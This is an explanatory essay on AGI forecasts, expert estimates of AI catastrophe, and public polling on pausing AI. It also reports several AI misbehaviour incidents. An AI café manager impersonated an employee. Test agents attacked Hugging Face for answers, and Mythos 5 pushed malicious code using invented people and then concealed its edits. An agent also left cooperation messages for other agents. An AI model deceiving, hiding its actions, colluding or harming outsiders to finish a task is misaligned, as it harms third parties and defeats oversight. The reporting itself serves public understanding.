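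In July, Wiblin collected examples from everyday business. In one, the company Andon Labs had put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI arranged electricity and broadband, managed two baristas and usually ordered the day's coffee and food on time. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café that could not cook them, and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Many cafés run by people fail too, and newer models might do better. Wiblin describes progress on messy tasks as going from "catastrophic failure to mere failure", and says nobody has a good way to tell whether the gap between AI's performance on messy and tidy work is narrowing.

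OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which uses records of the company's own researchers' work, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A rough curve through the middle of each band puts the 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months. That growth is fast, but the October horizon is only about a twelfth of the 27 hours METR found on its own tasks.

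Progress was much smaller at 80% success, where the same rough curve gives about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, and at nine minutes for Google. He calculates that projections from METR's trend are more than 30 times too long for real research, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures suggest that agents have become much more likely to complete a difficult task but only slightly more reliable on short ones. A researcher who wants help will care more about success on difficult tasks, while a company that wants to replace its researchers will care more about reliability. One weakness of the records is that researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

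### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

On 22 November OpenAI published a different kind of trend, in its models' pretraining loss on OpenAI's own code. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the latest models. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure on which Pachocki wants companies to agree limits. A loss of 0.99 means that the average uncertainty about the next token, a word or piece of one, is equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options, compared with about 2.1 at a loss of 0.76.

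METR calculated, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. But Mowshowitz notes, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that GPT-5.2 scored about the same on this measure as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, even though the two models are clearly not equally capable. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training, which this measure misses, so the recent acceleration does not show that AI progress as a whole has sped up sevenfold. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

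### The surprise in mathematics

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians were impressed, but most had believed the conjecture and few had tried to refute it. Wiblin did not change his forecast. In July he said he had once thought a renaissance in AI mathematics was near, but that it had not happened, "at least not yet".

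OpenAI announced a result on the equations of fluid motion on 8 September. About two months later, in November, Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpoge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It was originally 17.4 million lines long, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

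The speed of the change matters more for AGI timelines than any single theorem. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another. A modest improvement in prediction had carried the models past a threshold that nobody had identified beforehand. Pachocki thinks AI research itself could see a similar run of results as soon as 2027, and Patel's change of mind rests largely on the same comparison.

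The comparison is limited because a computer can check a proof in Lean and give the model immediate feedback, while testing whether a new training method works on the largest models requires experiments that tie up expensive chips for weeks. The results refute the claim that language models can only recombine what people have already written, at least if proving the Riemann hypothesis counts as new, but they do not show that an AI can run a café.

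### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The evidence that most changed forecasters' views in November came from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports what four METR researchers found during 11 weeks there. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes the range around METR's estimate that the pace of progress had doubled. The benchmark scores implied 1.9 times the pace before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's researchers would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. If AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

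METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It saw no serious bottleneck for the next 12 months, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more information. Readers have to take much of this on trust because of Anthropic's redactions. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think rising spending explains much of the acceleration. OpenAI attributes its own fall in pretraining loss mainly to long-term research and investment, and only partly to automation.

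The case for some acceleration is nonetheless stronger than it was in the summer. In July, Wiblin noted that Anthropic's scores jumped with Mythos and then seemed to return to their old pace of improvement, which suggested that Mythos was simply a bigger model. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's later data include three unreleased models that are better than any the public has seen, and the trend line stays steep when they are included.

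### Who has been right so far

AI's founders were far too optimistic. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* reports that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference expected ten men to make significant advances in language, creativity and machine self-improvement in two months. In 1965 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted that within 20 years machines could do any work a man could do. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, the figure at his own company was 80%.

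Sceptics have had a bad record since 2022. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought they needed another decade. Two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool. Even people who expected fast progress underestimated it. Mowshowitz notes that one of them, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, had expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30% in 2026. Legg, by contrast, has given dates close to 2028 for AGI since at least 2011, when almost nobody in the field took them seriously. His forecast looks far better now, though 2028 has not yet arrived.

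Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how easy it is to overcorrect. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she called her forecast much too low and, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, raised it to over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. In November METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours. Her first forecast seems to have been the better one, though the comparison is not exact because the new tasks are harder and the figure leaves out unreleased models.

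Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author helped write the scenario, says Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record when he began *AI 2027*. It says his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" anticipated much of what followed, though AI mastered the board game Diplomacy three years sooner than he expected and the wave of AI propaganda he foresaw did not come. The *AI 2027* team has since moved its forecasts both earlier and later.

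| Date | What the team forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | In the scenario, AI passes human level around mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028 |
| About January 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | His median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | He gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher probably arrives in 2027 |

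An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast for its arrival earlier, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were looking for other forecasting methods, because it was unclear what time horizon would be long enough to indicate an automated coder, or whether any would. A superhuman AI researcher, which is a higher bar, is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

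At first, progress seemed slower than the scenario had predicted. In August 2025, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that GPT-5's time horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, while the scenario's steepest curve predicted four hours by the end of the year. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Naam, using task records from OpenAI and Google, finds that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times too long. The scenario has therefore underestimated how much AI would speed up research and greatly overestimated how long a task AI could do reliably by itself. Its central prediction, an explosion of progress in 2027, remains untested.

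Lifland moved his median estimate for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and METR's report was the largest single reason. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, writes that Kokotajlo had given acceleration of this kind only about a 4% chance. An event that unlikely is a reason to doubt the forecaster's model as well as the date it produced. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people are now overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying for months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that even most people who fear such outcomes expected the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

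### Why the dates differ so much

Forecasts of AGI differ largely because people define it differently. In one survey, the forecast was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another, and definitions also account for much of the gap between Legg's forecast and Erdil's. But even forecasters considering nearly the same thing can disagree by a factor of two or three. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Erdil gives something similar about a 20% chance, even with an extra year.

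Extrapolation can produce almost any date, depending on the trend chosen. The table uses the earlier calculation to show when the length of task AI can complete would reach a 2,000-hour working year, both on METR's tasks and in real research at OpenAI.

| Starting point in late 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours at 50% success, METR's tasks | 3.6 months | Autumn 2028 |
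| 27 hours at 50% success, METR's tasks | 7 months | Summer 2030 |
| 16 minutes at 80% success, real research | 3.6 months | Summer 2030 |
| 16 minutes at 80% success, real research | 7 months | Spring 2034 |
| 16 minutes at 80% success, real research | 19 months | About 2047 |

The 19-month pace in the last row comes from a rough curve through OpenAI's own figures. A 20-year projection from seven months of data deserves little confidence. But the table shows that a low starting point alone delays the date by only a couple of years, because fast doubling soon makes up the difference. A date in the 2040s requires either that reliability on real work keeps improving slowly or that the fast trends end. One reason they might end, according to Wiblin, is that by 2030 the AI industry will be using so much of the world's chips and memory that it can no longer expand its computing power by taking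 them from other uses.

The deepest disagreement is about what happens once AI can do AI research. Suppose that, at that point, AI that can do every job is still ten years away at the old pace of progress. If automated research doubles the pace, it will take five years, and if it multiplies the pace by ten, it will take one. Wiblin thinks either is possible. Research labor might become almost free, but the chips needed to run experiments would not. An AI researcher told him that some work that took a year of a doctorate a decade ago now takes an afternoon, yet the field has advanced at a roughly steady rate because the problems have also become harder.

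Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Many readers of the report ran these two conclusions together. For progress to accelerate that far, better AI has to add research labour, the labour has to add to total research effort even when chips are scarce, and the effort has to yield better AI. Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled without a shortage of chips holding it back, which counts against economists who expected such a shortage to prevent any large gain, though the shortage could still come later. Anthropic has data that bear on this, but it redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

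## How likely experts think catastrophe is, and why they disagree

Someone can expect AGI within a few years and still think it will probably go well. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 68% of AI researchers considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 58% of respondents, including nearly half of the optimists, gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction.

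### What researchers answered in 2023

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues also asked each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What would cause it | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
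| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few people gave very high answers. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, but the mean is 16%. If the highest answer were 12% instead of 62%, the mean would fall to 6% and the median would stay at 5%.

In the real survey, the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks. The mean, 16%, is more useful to someone who doesn't know which researcher to believe, because it is the estimate they would get on average by trusting one at random.

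The second question describes only one way the outcome in the first could happen, so its median should have been lower. Instead it was twice as high, perhaps because people often find a specific story easier to believe than a general possibility that includes it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that every version of the question drew a median of at least 5%. That is good evidence that the famous figure didn't come from a single odd question, but the figure is still imprecise because the answers depend so much on the wording.

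Some critics think researchers give such numbers only because someone asks for them. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a blog post about a University College London survey, reports that researchers who were asked an open question about their worries mentioned misinformation, job losses and surveillance instead. When Grace and colleagues asked people to rate eleven dangers, false information also came top, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. These answers are compatible with the estimates of catastrophe, because it makes sense to worry most about something that is almost sure to happen while seeing a one-in-20 chance of something far worse.

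### Newer forecasts, and who makes them

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which then had 339 experts. In May and June 2026 the institute asked its forecasters about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

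An expert's timeline therefore strongly affects their risk estimate. The panel had earlier given the institute's fastest scenario about a 23% chance. If slow progress accounts for the other 77%, the overall risk is about 3.8% (0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%). Someone who became certain of rapid progress would raise their estimate to 10% without changing their mind about anything else.

These figures are hard to compare with those from the 2023 survey because they count different outcomes. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would count in these figures but would not be extinction, and a permanent loss of control without mass deaths would count only in the survey. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that, in 18 of 24 areas of risk, experts saw at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years. The panel's median was 1% by 2030 even with rapid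 progress, so the panel and MIT's experts almost certainly had different catastrophes in mind.

Different kinds of experts also disagree. The institute's 2022 tournament, described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The specialists' estimates of existential risk were roughly ten times as high as the superforecasters'. Neither group is ideally qualified, because specialists may have chosen their field out of worry, and superforecasters' success at predicting next year's elections may not carry over to the end of the century. In 2026, however, superforecasters gave the higher median probability, 70% against the experts' 62%, of an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

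The table shows how much the answer depends on who gives it.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment through AI | 5% |
| 59 leading figures in work on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| 89 people at a Harvard book talk, March 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40 to 60% |

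The last row shows the audience's answers before Soares began a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

Asking a chatbot for an estimate does not help much. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and their answers clustered around 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of the models' explanations, so the answers probably repeated what people had written. Kauk warns that such answers may suggest a consensus that does not exist among humans.

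### The estimates of September 2026

The AI company staff who gave figures after Coxon's thread were far more worried than the typical researcher of 2023. Hubinger put the risk at over 10% within a decade. Free Press Journal reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports secondhand that Williams meant within three years. It also cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who gave about 50% with no date.

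These people chose to speak in a week when the press was looking for frightened insiders. A colleague who thought the risk was 1% had much less reason to post. The median answer in the 2023 survey was 5%, but about 5% of the researchers answered 70% or more. If a company employed 1,000 researchers with the same spread of opinion, around 50 would be at least as worried as Williams. So a few alarming posts are weak evidence about what most staff believe. Selection may also work the other way, since people who expect AI to kill everyone often refuse to work at these companies.

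Prominent people had given high figures before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Bengio's 2023 estimate of 20% and Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

### Two studies of the disagreement

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether sceptics simply know less about the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and about ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

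Respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They expected future systems to have no goals of their own, thought people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and considered the catastrophic risks overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control. But many respondents did not fit into either cluster. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

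Field found that 63% of respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gain power. Respondents who knew such concepts tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

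Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the data support this only modestly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The ten safety researchers could account for much of that correlation, and people who are already worried have more reason to learn such terms. Field also had respondents read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. None of the texts changed opinions much, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

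In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They compared optimists' and pessimists' arguments about existential risk in 9,182 pairs and looked for the root of each disagreement.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
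|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy is typical. They agree about what AI can do today and that extinction would be unacceptable. But LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with people developing countermeasures along the way and good AI systems restraining bad ones. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and thinks humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

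Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the arguments they give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them. They also tend to leave their values unstated, so the language models had to infer 42.5% of the premises about values. Human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but that check did not cover how the models sorted the disagreements.

If people disagree mainly about causes and forecasts, evidence should eventually bring them closer together. In an earlier project, 22 specialists and forecasters on opposite sides each spent dozens of hours on the question of AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Koçak and colleagues note that the two groups' views converged little. Observing how AI systems behave might narrow the gap more than discussion has.

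### What the models did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models under test had acted against real outsiders. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. Anthropic then searched its records and reported three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later a fourth. In all four cases, its model Claude was working on a security exercise that the instructions described as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left Claude online.

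Anthropic first treated these cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement, concluding that Claude had discounted strong evidence that its targets were real and had pursued its task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything, no coordination between agents, and no goals beyond the exercise. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious, though only 9.2 million of them showed signs of possible internet access.

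AISI's case was more worrying. Its *Incident Report* describes agents taking unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst one, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. When someone challenged the code, the agent altered its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left messages offering to cooperate with others, and later agents used what it had left behind. AISI therefore found both concealment and coordination, which Anthropic had not found in its own cases. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

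AISI then replayed the scenario in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not reduce the attacks (The Indian Express, *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*). In Anthropic's separate replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so 0 to 13% of the time (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies.

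### Why readers draw different lessons

The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* treats the Hugging Face attack as evidence of misalignment and warns that future models with the same determination could cause a catastrophe. Willison (2026), who writes about software, puts more of the responsibility on the testers, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" while using models with their safety filters turned off.

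AISI's account supports both readings. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. AISI called such deception a by-product of pursuing the task.

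The incidents lend some support to the extinction argument by showing that a model can pursue a task persistently enough to harm strangers, and that tests can miss this. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. But the incidents don't show a model pursuing a secret goal of its own or resisting being switched off, and AISI's staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alarm.

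In Anthropic's simulation of one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This gives some support to people who expect developers to find and fix faults. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so we can't tell from the test what they would do to a real target.

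How much the incidents should change someone's mind depends on what that person expected beforehand. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the view that advanced AI will be an uncontrollable agent, and thinks incidents like these were 90% likely by now if that view is right. If they put the chance of such incidents at 60% even if AI is a controllable tool, because testers make mistakes, their 10% should rise to about 14% (0.09 ÷ 0.63). If they put that chance at only 10%, their belief in the uncontrollable-agent view should rise to 50% (0.09 ÷ 0.18).

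The first reader is probably too relaxed. Mistakes by testers explain why the models could reach the internet, but not why one of them invented people to deceive a stranger. AISI, which tests such systems, had not expected behaviour this severe. But an AI system can be hard to control and still be far too weak to threaten humanity, so the incidents are better evidence for the smaller disasters that most forecasters already expect than for extinction.

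### What a probability can add to a decision

Stating a probability makes vague fears easier to compare and can expose inconsistencies like the one in the 2023 survey, but it isn't enough to decide whether to build AGI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how large a risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. In a simple version, success has a value of *b*, catastrophe has a value of −*c*, and never building has a value of zero. Building is the better choice if the probability of catastrophe is below *b* ÷ (*b* + *c*). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as success is good, that threshold is 10%.

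The survey's median of 5% is below that limit and its mean of 16.2% is above it, so the same survey could justify either choice. There is also no agreed way to choose the figure of nine. Someone who thinks extinction would be 999 times as bad should accept a risk of no more than 0.1%.

Someone who wants to delay AGI rather than give it up most needs to know how much waiting would reduce the risk. A delay that cut the risk from 5% to 1% would achieve more than one that cut it from 10% to 9%, even though the starting risk is lower. The surveys described here did not include a question about this reduction.

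The researchers disagreed about what their estimates implied. In the 2023 survey, 35% said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% said faster progress would, and 27% said the current speed would.

Even an accurate probability of catastrophe would not settle who is entitled to take the risk. A surgeon who thinks an operation has a 5% chance of killing the patient has to ask the patient first, whereas a company that builds AGI takes the risk on behalf of everyone.

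## What the public says in polls

The October 2025 statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it, and opinion polls are the obvious way to measure that support. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI and extinction since 2023, and the results vary widely, mostly because the questions differ. The share who seem to fear extinction ranges from 16% to 73%, and the share who would stop or delay AI development ranges from 30% to 68%.

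### One question over three years

The longest series comes from YouGov, which polls members of an online panel and weights their answers to match the population. It asks how concerned people are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives the first answers, from 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter. YouGov asked again that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a result from the end of 2024. The later figures come from YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

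| When | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% |

Most of these polls had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of nearly four points, so a difference of five points or less between two of them could be due to chance. Concern probably fell during 2024 and recovered in 2025. Over the whole three years it hardly changed, and the share who were very concerned went from 19% to 18%. During that time AI became far more capable, and campaigners published a bestseller, a widely read scenario and several open letters.

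The result of the first poll could have been inflated because YouGov asked about the pause letter, mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity", just before the question about extinction. A week later YouGov polled 1,000 people and asked about the pause after the extinction question. It also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction and offered the answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% chose. The result was again 46%.

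The order of the questions therefore made little difference, but the wording is ambiguous. Someone can be concerned about a possibility because it seems likely, or because it would be terrible even if it is unlikely. A person who thinks the chance is one in 1,000 could honestly answer "somewhat concerned".

Groups can also diverge while the overall figure stays steady. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, an update from September 2026, reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, their increase alone would add about five points to the national figure.

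### From 16% to 73%

Politico commissioned the most widely quoted poll of September 2026. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 Americans online between 13 and 15 September, within a week of Coxon's thread. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* repeats Politico's headline figure, that 63% say AI could destroy humanity one day. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) shows that this figure combines the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. According to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none, which leaves about 15% who presumably did not know.

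The total is 37% without the moderate group. Whether the headline figure should include that group depends on what its members meant by "moderate". The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something as bad at 5%, and a person who agreed could reasonably call that risk moderate, significant or very small.

Other pollsters have asked about the same fear differently. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, Quinnipiac University asked about future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival". Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll for the magazine *The Argument* in which 3,008 registered voters were asked whether extinction was likely. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list.

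| Answer | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | August 2025 | 16% |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | September 2026 | 17% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | May to June 2026 | 27% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | March to April 2026 | 45% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | September 2026 | 63% |
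| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |

The figures are higher for weaker claims. The last row counts anyone who was at least somewhat concerned that AI might be a threat, while the 27% in the third row thought that extinction would probably happen. The third row's question also misses some very worried people. Hubinger could have answered that extinction was unlikely, even though he estimates its chance at over 10% within a decade.

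Many people say they are concerned that AI will end humanity, but fewer pick it when their choices are limited. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 66% were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity, 46% that AI would, and 25% that an alien invasion would. In August 2025, when people could choose only three causes, 55% chose nuclear war, 16% AI and 2% aliens. The two polls were more than two years apart, but concern about AI was at about the same level in mid-2025 as in 2023, so the change in question format probably explains most of the drop. Many people who say they are concerned about AI seem to rank it well below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

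The 17% who said destruction was almost certain are hard to take literally, since one adult in six does not appear to live as if they expect it. Some were probably expressing a strong dislike of AI. A few people also click carelessly in any online poll, which may be why 3% of YouGov's respondents named a zombie apocalypse in August 2025.

The public gives the same kind of inconsistent answers that researchers gave in 2023. In April 2023, 43% were concerned that humanity might end from any cause, but more were concerned about AI or nuclear weapons in particular. In another YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly fewer than usually say this about AI. People seem to worry more when asked about a specific danger than about a category that includes it.

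### Pause, slow down or stop

Five American polls on how fast AI should develop came out between 9 September and 8 October 2026. Common Dreams reports one by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, on the bill by Sanders and Casar. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll the network published on 18 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives the results of a poll that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran from 24 to 28 September.

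| Poll | Who was behind it | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | A progressive polling firm | Support or oppose one bill | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Politico | A news organisation, which hired Public First | Pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| CBS News | A television network | Options that included slowing and stopping | Most would slow AI down, few would stop it |
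| AP-NORC | A news agency and a research organisation | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| Quinnipiac | A university | Four options | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Politico and Quinnipiac can both be right, because Politico did not offer slowing down as an answer. People who wanted that had to choose between a pause and carrying on. If all of Quinnipiac's 30% would choose a pause, about four in ten of those who prefer to slow down would also have to choose one to reach Politico's 48% ((48 − 30) ÷ 47 = 0.38). The others would choose to continue or say they did not know.

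Politico's answer options also included reasons. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* paraphrases the first as saying that AI is already good enough, so development should pause to reduce the risks. The second was to continue development for the sake of significant benefits. Someone who feared AI but thought today's chatbots were poor might have hesitated to choose the first option.

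Of these polls, the one by Data for Progress tested the most drastic policy and found the most support. It asked about a single proposal that combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Respondents who cared about only one part could still support the whole, and they had no milder alternative to choose. The Common Dreams report doesn't give the exact question or name any outside client. Data for Progress published the result the day after Coxon's thread, so it must have done most or all of its interviews beforehand, and he had little effect on the support it found.

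The CBS and Quinnipiac polls both offered a middle option, and in each it was more popular than stopping. This is the most useful result for judging how a real political choice might go, because legislators can nearly always propose something milder than a halt. Rules had even more support, with 86% in Quinnipiac's poll saying they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" and 9% opposed.

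The AP-NORC question is about how fast AI is developing and doesn't propose a policy. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still not trust any government to slow it down.

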